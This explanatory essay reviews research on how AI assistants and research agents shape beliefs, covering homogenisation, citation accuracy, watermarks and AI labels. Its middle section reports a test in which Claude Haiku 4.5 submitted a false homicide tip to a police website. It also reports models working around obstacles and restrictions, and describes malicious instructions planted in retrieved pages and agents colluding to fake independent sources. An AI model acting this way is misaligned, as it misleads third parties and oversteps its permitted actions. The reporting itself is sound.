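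| Pairs of answers | Share with similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Different requests | About 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas | 20–32% |
| Same request, all pairs | 61% |

The 61% comes from a setting meant to increase variety. So a score above 0.8 often doesn't mean that two answers contain the same idea, but some excess similarity remains. Models also strongly favour certain ideas. In the new tests, 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time included a river.

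Neither paper shows that models' answers are less varied than people's. People also compare time to a river, and have done so since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues started collecting answers from paid online workers, but dropped the results because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

### Evidence about beliefs

There is little evidence that assistants make people's beliefs more alike. Even if assistants produce similar outputs, people may see different information because they ask different questions. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) warns that a few models could come to control which knowledge spreads, but notes that mass media once had a similar narrowing effect. Whether assistants make beliefs more alike could therefore have opposite answers depending on whether the baseline is the evening news of 1970 or the open web of 2015.

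The largest set of real-world data comes from Qiu and colleagues, who analysed a year of messages that about 167,000 people sent to OpenAI's models through a third-party website. The variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. It also turned downwards after each of three model updates. Among the heaviest users, all six measures of variety declined after updates, but only two declines were statistically significant.

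These results are consistent with a feedback loop but don't establish one. People may have used the new versions for different tasks, and the researchers say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. People's messages also don't necessarily reflect their beliefs. For example, a student who asks about abortion for an essay adds a concept to the data without revealing an opinion.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people for a month. Their agreement with the AI during conversations rose from 20.9% to 28.5%, while a measure of their independent thinking stayed at about 7%. This evidence bears more directly on belief, but people who agree more with an AI don't necessarily agree more with each other, and agreeing with the AI is sensible when it is right. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found that beliefs shifted within one session but didn't test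 whether the shifts lasted.

None of these studies measured whether opinions in a population had become less varied. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that alters chatbots' answers for randomly chosen users. Agarwal and Sen's experiment with AI Overviews shows that the method is practical, but a test of beliefs would have to run much longer than two weeks.

### Evidence that people may grow apart

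People can use the same assistant and still get very different information. Someone who asks why immigration raises crime will probably see a different selection of facts from someone who asks whether it does. Peterson suggests that conversational search detects subtler clues to a user's opinion in how they phrase a question. In an experiment by Nikhil Sharma, Liao and Xiao, conversational search also made people's questions more one-sided.

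Personalisation could widen these differences. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) found in simulations that neutral models influenced group opinion least and models tailored to each user's profile influenced it most. All the effects were larger in groups of like-minded people, where even a neutral model could shift opinion by introducing a view that members weren't hearing from each other.

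Evidence from people is less clear. *Tailored to you* (2026) tracked users of personalised and other models over several sessions, and several effects were about the same in every group. Participants came to feel closer to the model and told it more about themselves. The longer someone uses an assistant, the more information it may therefore have for tailoring its answers, even if it wasn't personalised at first.

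The most direct evidence about beliefs so far also suggests that assistants make them less alike. In short conversations, sycophantic chatbots made people's political views more extreme. If this effect holds more generally, the views of opposing groups will move further apart.

### When AI adds variety

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI narrows the methods researchers use. 73 human teams had analysed the same data on whether immigration reduces support for social policy, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each did the same task 20 times. Claude Code ran about 53 analyses per attempt, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for a typical human team. Codex's methods were as varied as the humans', Claude Code's were more varied, and both agents' estimates were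 mostly close to the human ones.

The agents' conclusions were easier to change than their estimates. Instructing Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis raised the share of attempts in which it declared the hypothesis supported from 10% to 90%, but barely changed its estimates. Two researchers with opposite hopes could therefore use the same agent on the same data and end up disagreeing more than before.

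### Can developers preserve variety?

Jiang and colleagues consider changes to training important because users would then get varied answers without any effort. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the 2025 paper didn't test any such change, and that rewording a request is much easier. When they told models to write as a poet known for startling images, the answers differed from one another considerably more. Among answers with an identifiable main idea, the share using the most common one fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and many more answers had no clear main idea, so the models may mostly have expressed the same ideas in stranger ways.

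Instructions may do more when they change how a person works with the model. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) found that AI help improved student essays but made their structure more alike. It also found that different prompts for the same model could reverse this loss of variety.

Another option is to use several models, which *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) supports. The benefit will be small if the models answer as similarly as Jiang and colleagues found. In the model by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, separate systems for particular communities or topics always improve learning, because an error in one doesn't spread to the rest. Replacing them with a single global system makes people worse informed on at least one topic. Giving minority views extra weight in a global system can help when groups mix moderately but can backfire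 when they are highly segregated.

Personalisation doesn't reliably restore variety in people's beliefs. Qiu and colleagues argue that it replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. In their formula, a single user with a private assistant can still lock in a false belief if $\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$, which requires at least one of them to give more weight to the other's view than to its own.

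Developers also have to decide what a varied answer should contain. Peterson distinguishes between giving every option an equal chance of appearing, giving each at least some chance, and weighting options to suit the task. A doctor who asks which infections could explain a fever wants the common ones first, but the list should change with the country. A historian of languages may care most about languages that nobody speaks any more.

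For contested questions, an assistant could present several viewpoints instead of one conclusion. Everyone might then read the same arguments about a tax and still reach different views. But whoever chooses the viewpoints has a lot of influence, and a balanced list of opinions would hide the correct answer to a question like Ben's.

Users can also preserve variety by treating the assistant as one adviser among several. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that firms sharing an algorithm can do much better if they use its output strategically instead of all following its recommendation. The 21 councillors can do better too if they each make up their own minds before consulting the assistant, then count its answer as two extra votes. If its errors are independent of theirs, the council is right about 98.5% of the time, compared with 97% without the assistant and 90%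 when they copy it.

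## What changes when AI agents do the research and act on it?

A person who treats an assistant as one adviser among several still asks the question, weighs the advice and makes the decision. An agent can take over most of this work. Given a single request, it plans the inquiry, runs the searches, chooses what to read and writes up the result. Some agents then act on the result, for example by filling in a form or placing an order.

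Suppose Ben asks an agent to find the safest painkiller to take with lisinopril, write him a two-page report and order a packet. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes a research agent that needs only three operations: search the web, fetch a page, and stop. A search returns titles, addresses and short extracts, and a fetch returns a page's full text. The agent repeatedly searches and fetches to collect documents, then uses them and the question to write a report.

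### From the request to the order

The table follows Ben's request through six steps, with invented details.

| Step | What the agent does | Possible error | What Ben sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Splits the request into pain relief, blood pressure and kidneys | Forgets to ask about his other medicines | Perhaps a short outline |
| Search | Runs 20 searches, which return 200 results | Searches for "why paracetamol is safe", which assumes the answer | Usually little |
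| Choose sources | Opens 30 pages, judging by titles and extracts | Skips a hospital guideline and opens a supplement seller's page | The 12 pages that the report cites |
| Summarise | Makes notes on each page | Drops the words "for short-term use" | Nothing |
| Write | Combines the notes | Hides a disagreement between two sources | The report |
| Act | Orders a packet | Picks a cold remedy with a decongestant, which can raise blood pressure | The order confirmation |

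An error at one step can be invisible at the next. If the notes leave out "for short-term use", the finished sentence can match the notes and still misrepresent the page. If each step succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, all six steps would succeed about 74% of the time. But agents can also catch mistakes. Marchal and colleagues note that current research agents compare findings across several sources and change their plans when they find a conflict.

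When an AI gives Ben a single answer with a citation, he can open the link and check the answer against the source. He can do the same with the 12 pages his report cites, but the agent also opened 18 pages that it left out and ignored 170 other results. If one of those was a guideline advising against the agent's choice, he couldn't tell from the report. A product could list every page its agent opened, but Ben would have to read the omitted pages to judge whether the agent was right to leave them out.

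*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* counts a report as good only if the collected documents support it, it is consistent across them and it completes the task. The first two standards compare the report only with what the agent collected, so an agent that had read only supplement sellers' websites could do well on both. The third could show what the report left out if the test's designers had listed what a full answer should contain.

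### How accurate and complete are the reports?

In 2025 Du and colleagues gave research systems 100 PhD-level tasks and checked whether the cited pages supported the claims. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with web search. At those rates, a report with 100 cited claims would contain 6 to 22 that its sources didn't support.

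Scores were lower on DRACO, a 2026 test with 100 tasks taken from real use of Perplexity in ten fields. The best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy, the two areas where systems did worst. The scores come from marking criteria, so 68% doesn't mean a third of the claims were false. The criteria for medicine and law carried the heaviest penalties. Stronger models have come out since both tests. However, more searching doesn't guarantee better reports. In another 2026 test, agents' cited claims became less accurate as the agents searched more.

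Coverage is harder to score, because someone has to decide what belongs in the report. *DRBench Pro* (November 2026), a benchmark, arranges the expected facts in a tree and measures breadth and depth separately. For Ben's question, the tree might have a branch for each of four painkillers, with three connected facts on each: whether it affects blood pressure, how it does so and who is most at risk. One report might give the first fact about all four painkillers. Another might give all three facts about ibuprofen and one about naproxen. Both contain four of the twelve facts, but only the first helps Ben choose among all four painkillers.

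These tests cover different parts of the problem. Fully checking one of Ben's sentences means confirming that it has a citation, that the cited page contains a supporting passage and that the page is reliable. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey from August 2026, found no benchmark that checks all three. It also warns that a report can score highly for overall quality even when individual citations can't be verified.

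Tools for checking reports are improving. *DeepFact* (2026) introduces an agent that takes several steps to verify each claim. On a benchmark of claims from research reports, it was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE, Google DeepMind's 2024 grader. The same researchers built the benchmark and the checking agent, which may have helped the agent's score. But the agent also came close to the maximum score on other datasets. The researchers publish a rationale with each label so that others can challenge and correct it. Even a very good checker can fail if it finds the same unreliable pages as the agent that wrote the report.

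### More sources, including bad ones

Research agents can read far more than most people would. *Deep Research of Deep Research* (2026) describes their purpose as analysing hundreds of sources and cutting work such as market analysis and legal reviews from days to minutes. People who would never have spent those days may benefit even more. Readers of AI Overviews rarely open even one cited source, so an agent that reads 200 pages for Ben probably checks much more than he would. It could also find the nineteen failed trials behind one successful one, which would improve on a single cherry-picked quotation if the agent reported them.

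Reading more also means meeting more bad pages. Suppose 2% of the pages on a topic contain a planted falsehood, and the agent picks pages at random. The chance of meeting at least one such page is

$$1 - 0.98^n$$

If 2% of pages are planted, the chance that an agent reads at least one of them is about 10% when it reads 5 pages and 98% when it reads 200. But only about four of the 200 pages would be planted, and the other 196 could contradict them. Reading widely should therefore help on a popular subject if the agent weighs the evidence sensibly. It helps much less on an obscure subject, where the planted page may be the only one available.

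A planted page can also contain instructions for the agent. Other pages can contradict a false statement, but an instruction may work from a single page if the agent mistakes it for part of its task, so reading more pages increases this danger. Marchal and colleagues call current models "highly susceptible" both to misleading data in the collections they search and to malicious instructions in the content they retrieve. The research they cite on deliberate attacks shows that such material can influence a model's answers, but does not measure how often it reaches ordinary users.

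Ordinary low-quality content sometimes ends up in chatbots' answers. In the broadcasters' study, for example, Perplexity used a satirical column. Chatbots did better against foreign propaganda in NPR's test, but they may not do as well with a new or obscure falsehood that nobody has debunked.

Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that about 9% of published US news articles are partly or entirely written by AI. As they point out, a page isn't false just because AI wrote it, and a human-made photograph can mislead out of context. But an agent that compares two articles may not know whether similar models wrote both from the same source.

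### What makes an agent "epistemic"?

Marchal and seven co-authors at Google DeepMind and Google Research published *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* in March 2026. Several of them had worked on DeepMind's 2024 report, which mainly discussed how assistants might affect their users. The new paper also considers how agents might affect the information shared by everyone, including other agents.

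Marchal and colleagues define an epistemic agent as a system that both pursues goals, such as finding things out, without sustained human input and shapes the information around it. They don't require the system to have beliefs, since a false report can mislead readers either way.

They imagine such agents working as scientists, journalists, teachers and archivists, among other roles. The second condition is broad. An archivist agent could meet it without stating anything false, by reorganising a library's records and so determining which documents later readers find. Ben's agent pursues an epistemic goal when it researches painkillers, but it has little effect on shared knowledge unless it publishes its report or other agents reuse that report.

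Much of the paper is a forecast, and it covers benefits as well as risks. An agent could help a patient in a consultation by explaining technical terms, looking for conflicts of interest and suggesting questions. Ben might then have better grounds for trusting his doctor, though he would still need grounds for trusting the agent. Agents could also challenge a team whose members agree too readily, check facts on a large scale and help record oral traditions that existing archives have neglected.

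### Skill loss and false consensus

Marchal and colleagues suggest that agents could weaken people's ability to notice gaps in their knowledge and form questions about them, which ordinary assistants leave to the user. Ben had to wonder about ibuprofen before he could ask. An agent that reads his prescription and warns him could prevent harm, but he would get less practice at coming up with such questions. The experiments on skill loss mostly tested how well people solved problems, not whether they still came up with questions, so this risk remains a conjecture. Marchal and colleagues also note that such effects may take years to appear.

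It warns that, across society, agents could produce information faster than people can check it, so people would need other agents to do the checking. Groups of agents might also develop languages and standards of evidence that people could no longer follow. Agents with similar data and goals could lead people to gather and judge evidence in more uniform ways.

The clearest new danger is false consensus. In the paper's example, an agent writing a report on market sentiment finds a fictional story on social media about a company's coming collapse and reports it as news. Other agents repeat the report, and the story soon appears in many apparently separate sources. Agents with access to markets could also make trades that seem to confirm the false prediction. Agents might also collude by writing material that seems to come from several independent sources.

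Suppose a source is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and an agent starts with even odds. One source that answers "yes" makes the odds 4 to 1. If three independent sources do so, the odds become

$$4^3 = 64 \text{ to } 1$$

Suppose an agent finds three sources that agree on a yes-or-no question. Each source is right 80% of the time, and both answers were equally likely beforehand. If the sources are independent, their shared answer is about 98.5% likely to be right. But if two of them copied the third, it is still only 80% likely to be right. An agent that counted three confirmations would be far too confident, even if it reported every page accurately. Comparing sources protects against this only if the agent can tell where each one got its information.

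### What would make an agent trustworthy?

The paper proposes three requirements for agents, along with changes to the systems and institutions around them. The table separates existing work from proposals.

| Proposal | What exists | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated competence | Tests such as FActScore and FACTS Grounding | Agreed minimum standards for each field before widespread use |
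| Claims open to refutation | Citations and written explanations of a model's reasoning | A faithful record of how the agent weighed the evidence |
| Intellectual virtues | Training for honesty and better estimates of uncertainty | Rewards for agents that seek the truth together without misleading anyone |
| Records of origin | Watermarks and signed records for some content | Verified identities for agents and records that follow information between them |
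| Knowledge sanctuaries | No working example in the paper | Protected reference collections that people have checked |

**Competence** includes knowing facts, but an agent should also be able to tell fact, inference, opinion and speculation apart and explain why experts disagree. When something changes, it should update related facts. If it learns there is a new pope, for instance, it may need to revise what it says about the Catholic Church's views. Since agents will exchange information, Marchal and colleagues also want tests of whether one agent can judge another's reliability.

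The paper's second requirement is falsifiability, meaning that people can find out whether an agent's claim is wrong. An agent should state which tools it used, how it chose its sources, how much weight it gave conflicting evidence and what would change its conclusion. In Ben's report, the agent might recommend paracetamol but add that its advice would change if he had liver disease. His doctor could then check for liver disease without repeating the research.

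But a written explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. An agent could write the account of its research after the answer, as GopherCite does with its quotations. Marchal and colleagues hope that research into models' internal workings will eventually help auditors check such accounts, but they acknowledge that it may not work for the largest models. Even without this research, a condition like "unless you have liver disease" is useful because a doctor can test it against medical evidence.

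**Intellectual virtues** include truthfulness, humility about the limits of one's knowledge and willingness to revise a conclusion. The paper describes these as patterns of behaviour, so an agent can show humility without having feelings or intentions. It judges progress so far to be limited and fragile. Agents may check facts because this earns a higher score in training, but they don't reliably look for evidence against their own conclusions. When several agents interact, one might do better by withholding information from another, so developers would have to penalise success that depends on misleading others.

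**Records of origin** could help with false consensus. SynthID, a watermarking tool, can identify some AI-made content. C2PA is a standard for attaching signed information about where content came from. Marchal and colleagues want agents to carry verified credentials and to log whom they asked, why, and which sources the answer used. An agent could then discover that three reports all came from the same social media post.

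These records work only if most developers and websites adopt them, and C2PA's coverage is still patchy. Someone could use a missing record to cast doubt on a genuine document, and detailed records of authorship could help governments or companies monitor people. A signed record also doesn't show that a claim is true, because a propagandist can sign a false report.

Knowledge sanctuaries would be protected collections of scientific, historical and cultural knowledge. Libraries, universities and cultural organisations would maintain them, and people would check their contents. They could give agents a reference that other agents can't rewrite unnoticed. But a protected collection can still contain errors, and the organisations maintaining it would have great influence if most agents relied on it. Involving local as well as global organisations, as the paper calls for, may reduce that danger,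 and a public way to challenge and correct entries would also help.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

Agents can also submit false information themselves, a danger WebGPT's developers foresaw in letting models fill in forms. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 used a form on a Philadelphia police website to submit a false tip about an unsolved killing.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes an automated test in which the model had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. The model's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't forbid submitting forms in general. On a page about a homicide, the model sent police a tip saying it recalled "seeing someone matching the description"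 nearby, although the website gave no description of a perpetrator. The tip asked police to get in touch, but the model left the name and contact fields empty.

The tip did no known damage to the investigation. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), police said it was flagged as spam and never reached the centre that would have vetted it. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September, 72 days after the tip was submitted. It stopped the testing process and added a validation step for future tests. Police said the company alerted them on 7 October, but Anthropic said it was 8 October.

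The department called the delay "unacceptable" and said the limited impact didn't make it less serious for an AI system to pose as a person with knowledge of a homicide. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police also said technology companies must take all appropriate steps to prevent such submissions. Police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them. Bot Mutiny reports that Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.

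Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes the tip alongside other cases, such as models exploiting software flaws and working around restrictions on data. It says the cases found so far had "minimal real-world impact". Anthropic attributed most of them to "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. The tip seems different, as Anthropic thought the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal, though it said this view might change.

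On that account, the tip was misinformation but not disinformation. It also differs from the usual case, in which a user reads a false answer and believes it. Nobody had asked about the homicide, and no user saw the text before it reached the police website. A citation or an expression of doubt in a report to a user would have come too late. The case shows that an agent can send false information to people who never chose to use it. Because it came from an unusual automated test, it can't show how often agents do this in ordinary use.

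The incident also exposes a gap in the DeepMind paper's definition of an epistemic agent. Claude changed the information available to police, but it would not clearly count as an epistemic agent because it was completing an exercise, not trying to find anything out. The paper's most relevant proposal is to limit an agent to the tools and websites its task requires and to require a person's approval for anything more.

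Anthropic responded with restrictions of this kind. It turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked, and began moving internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment. It also built tools that blocked all the reported cases in tests. The tools may not block new ones, but controls on submitting forms would cover many false statements that nobody predicted.

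Approving an order before payment takes Ben a few seconds and gives him a chance to notice the decongestant. That safeguard is harder to apply to automated tests on random webpages, because a person would have to review every submission. Such tests may need to use a copy of the website instead, so that the agent can fill in the form without sending anything to the police.

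## Do labels, limits and prompts to reflect protect users' judgement?

Controls on what an agent may submit protect other people from its mistakes, but Ben still has to decide whether to believe the report it writes for him. Several safeguards DeepMind listed in 2024 are meant to help with that decision, whether or not the report is accurate. Developers can make users stop and think, limit what an assistant remembers or which opinions it gives, and label AI-written text.

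### Making people think first

Reflection prompts come from medicine and aviation, where a checklist or "diagnostic time-out" interrupts a quick judgement. An AI product can do the same by delaying its answer, showing it only on request, or asking for the user's own answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested these three designs in 2021 with about 200 people choosing ingredient swaps to cut the carbohydrates in a meal. People accepted fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions than when they saw a suggestion with an explanation, but they disliked the friction. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the designs that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome.

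Prompts to reflect don't always help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study with 373 participants in which three such prompts failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed especially with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need them most.

Answering first also helps Ana more than Ben, who may stick to a wrong hunch and reject a correct answer.

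Showing the opposing case has a similar drawback. Si and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had people check claims with a model's help. People relied less on wrong explanations when the model argued both for and against each claim, but they also lost some of the benefit of correct ones. Overall, they did no better than people who read retrieved passages.

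Prompts to reflect become harder to justify as assistants become more accurate. Suppose a prompt takes 20 seconds and cuts the share of wrong answers that people accept from 80% to 60%. If the assistant is wrong 5% of the time, preventing one false belief takes 100 prompts, or 33 minutes. If the assistant is wrong 1% of the time, it takes 500 prompts, or almost three hours. A developer would do better to save the prompts for questions about medicines or money.

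Making an AI's answers easier to check may work better than making people pause. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. A link that opens the leaflet at the right sentence would meet that condition for Ben.

### Limits on memory

An assistant that doesn't know a user's views is less able to flatter them. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people and tested how models answered with and without this history. Models tended to agree with users more when they had the history, and stored user profiles produced the largest increases. Models became more likely to echo people's political views only when they could infer those views correctly.

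Limiting an assistant's memory could make it less able to flatter Ben, but it could also make it forget that he takes lisinopril. A developer could keep his medical facts and discard his opinions, though the wording of his questions can still reveal what he hopes to hear.

### What counts as politically neutral?

Developers can also stop an assistant from volunteering political opinions. This prevents the most obvious kind of influence. But in the persuasion experiments, models changed people's minds mostly with factual claims, and an assistant can choose which facts to present without stating an opinion.

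Researchers therefore test whole answers. In November 2025 Anthropic published a method that uses 1,350 pairs of requests, such as requests for an essay defending a left-wing policy and an essay defending its right-wing counterpart. A model grades whether the two answers show equal depth and willingness to help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94% of pairs, but only 28% of its answers acknowledged opposing views. Most users make only one of the two requests, so an assistant can treat both camps equally while giving each user a one-sided essay.

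OpenAI's test, published a month earlier, used about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from neutral to heavily slanted. OpenAI checked for five faults, including one-sided coverage, personal political opinions and language that intensifies the user's slant. It found that its models stayed close to neutral on neutral questions and showed more bias on emotionally charged ones.

The two companies tested their own models against their own definitions, and people disagree about the definitions. Equal treatment suits a dispute over how to weigh liberty against equality, but it would mislead people about whether vaccines cause autism, because the evidence is not evenly divided. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had about 10,000 Americans rate models' answers in 2025, and people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning, including many Democrats. These ratings don't settle whether the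 models are biased, because an answer can also seem slanted when it states a fact that one side dislikes.

The US government joined the dispute in July 2025 with an executive order directing federal agencies to buy only models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out, and critics replied that singling out one side's ideas is itself partisan. Fisher and colleagues argued the same year that complete neutrality is impossible and that developers should aim for workable approximations. That seems right to me, so developers should publish which approximation they chose.

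### Measuring support for users' agency

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of behaviour. It defines agency as a person's capacity to shape their future by acting deliberately, and measures six assistant behaviours that might support it. GPT-4.1 wrote 500 test messages for each behaviour, and OpenAI's o3 graded the replies of 25 models by deducting points for listed faults.

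| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Writes a paragraph containing one false statement | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
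| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |

The second test is closest to Ben's situation, in which he might mention in passing that ibuprofen is harmless with his tablets. xAI's models scored highest, at 50.6%. Models from the other developers typically neither corrected nor repeated the false statement. The simulated user asks for nothing in this test, so a model may have treated the paragraph as material to discuss. The results could be different if the false assumption were part of a direct question.

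The models' failure on the learning test is harder to excuse because the user explicitly asks not to be told the answer. Models typically explained the steps and then gave the answer anyway, so they failed both to follow the request and to teach.

No developer did well on everything. Anthropic's models gave the most support overall but scored lowest on value manipulation, at 25.1%. Newer models weren't consistently better. They asked far more clarifying questions, but Anthropic's scores on social boundaries fell from around 90% to between 12% and 24% within a generation.

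The grading is imperfect but reasonable. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, o3 scored 0.58 against the average of the human raters, while individual raters scored 0.32 against the average of the others. A larger problem is that each test covers a single exchange in English. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers against training models to maximise the scores. Some users would reasonably prefer a quick guess to a clarifying question. The benchmark measures only what assistants do, so it can't show whether users end up thinking better.

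Leading developers have promised some of this behaviour in writing. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for its models, says they should have no agenda of their own and should help users explore different perspectives. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 discusses epistemic autonomy by name. It accepts that people rely on doctors and encyclopedias they can't check, provided that the source is reliable and their trust is sensitive to its reliability, which is the condition Ben fails to meet. Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, tested models from six developers against published rules and found compliance gaps of up to 20%, but they audited whole rulebooks, so their results reveal little about this promise. HumanAgencyBench tests some of the relevant behaviour, though its researchers didn't base it on these documents. To test the promise, someone would have to check whether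 users' trust rises and falls with an assistant's accuracy.

### What EU law now requires

Marking AI content was largely voluntary until Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains the duties. These are the ones that concern conversations and content:

| Duty | Who must comply | Main exceptions |
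|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with AI | Providers of AI systems | Cases where it is obvious |
| Put machine-readable marks in generated text, images, audio and video | Providers | Source code, very short outputs, standard editing |
| Visibly label deepfakes | Organisations and professionals using AI | Personal use, with lighter rules for art and satire |
| Visibly label published text on matters of public interest | Organisations and professionals using AI | Text under human review or editorial control |

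The Digital Omnibus amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, but the transparency duties kept their August date, as the law firm Cobalt notes. The grace period for providers of systems already on the market to add machine-readable marks ended on 2 December 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reported in late August that the EU's AI Office had not yet pursued any company.

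According to CEPA, a policy institute, California requires hidden disclosures in AI-made images, video and audio but not text, while China's rules go further than the EU's.

These duties do little for Ben. He already knows he is talking to an AI, and they require only that the answer he gets carry a mark that software can read. The rules are more useful against someone who passes off generated text or video as something else.

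### How a text watermark works

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. In an interview with 樊 (2026), *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, Li Xiang, first author of the paper on OpenAI's watermark textGrain, gives a simplified example. Suppose a model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". A secret key and the preceding words determine which of the two becomes 70% likely. Across all possible keys, each word still appears half the time, so readers don't notice the watermark.

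Anyone with the key can count how often a text uses the favoured word. Unmarked text should use it in about 50% of choices and marked text in about 70%. With 100 such choices, a detector could flag any text that uses the favoured word at least 63 times. It would then flag less than 1% of unmarked texts and about 95% of marked ones. With only 25 choices and a similarly strict threshold, it would flag about a third of marked texts.

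This explains why watermarks are hard to detect in short or exact passages. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) points out that after "2 + 2 =" the model has no free choice in which to hide a signal. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that textGrain's detector, with a target false-alarm rate of 1%, found about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. It did much worse on mathematics. On 2 December the French company Mistral reported in *Keyrings and TextOrca* that its own watermark had detection rates of 91% to 95% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

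Editing weakens the signal quickly. 樊 reports that replacing 10% of the words in a 400-token text with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%. One reason is that a changed word also spoils the check on the words that follow it. If the key uses the four preceding words, a choice keeps its signal only when all five words survive. When an editor changes a share $r$ of the words at random, the share of choices that survives is

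$$(1-r)^5$$

This is 59% when $r$ is 10% and 24% when $r$ is 25%. Paraphrasing has the same effect on a larger scale. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that some of the signal can survive paraphrasing, but a detector may then need considerably more text, as Adobe Experience League notes.

Suppose a teacher checks 1,000 essays of that length, 100 of them watermarked. At a 1% false alarm rate, the detector flags 92 of the marked essays and 9 others. If the students who wrote the marked essays had each swapped a quarter of the words, it would flag 17 of those essays and the same 9 others, so about a third of the flags would be wrong. Even a correct flag shows only that the model was involved. Anthropic says its watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text it heavily edited, and checking for text from another company's model would require a different key. Detectors that look for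 typical AI phrasing don't need a key, but they have to infer authorship from style.

Critics worry that watermarks make writing worse. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice on marking, says quality suffers only in texts under about 200 tokens. Watermarks may also reduce variety, because some older methods completely fix the choice of words once the key and context are set. textGrain limits how much randomness the watermark can use up.

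OpenAI currently gives its detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations because of the risk of errors, so ordinary readers can't use textGrain to check a suspicious article. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) calls text watermarking an early technology with "significant limitations".

### Do visible labels change the right beliefs?

A visible label shows readers where a post came from, not whether it is true. If AI-written posts are no more likely to be false than human-written ones, an "AI-generated" label should not change how much readers believe a post. *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) warns that people confuse "synthetic" with "inaccurate".

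Experiments support that worry. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that people in a representative UK sample thought an article was less accurate when it had an AI label, though the label had few wider effects. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), labels on AI-made images made people less likely to believe true claims shown with them, and more likely to believe misleading claims shown with unlabelled, human-made images. Sandra Höltervennhoff, one of the researchers, says in a press release on idw that people become "more cautious, but not necessarily more accurate".

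ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* describes an even worse pattern in a Chinese study, where labels lowered trust in true posts about science and raised it in false ones. The study used only text, without likes or reposts, so the result may not apply to other settings. The researchers suggest adding a statement to the labels that nobody has independently verified the content, but they haven't tested this yet.

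Labels do even less against persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policies. The messages moved their views by almost 10 percentage points on average, and labelling the author as an AI or a human expert made no significant difference. Of the participants who saw a label, 92% believed it, so they hadn't overlooked it. Clark and Lewandowsky's *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* found that deepfake videos could still influence people who had been warned about them.

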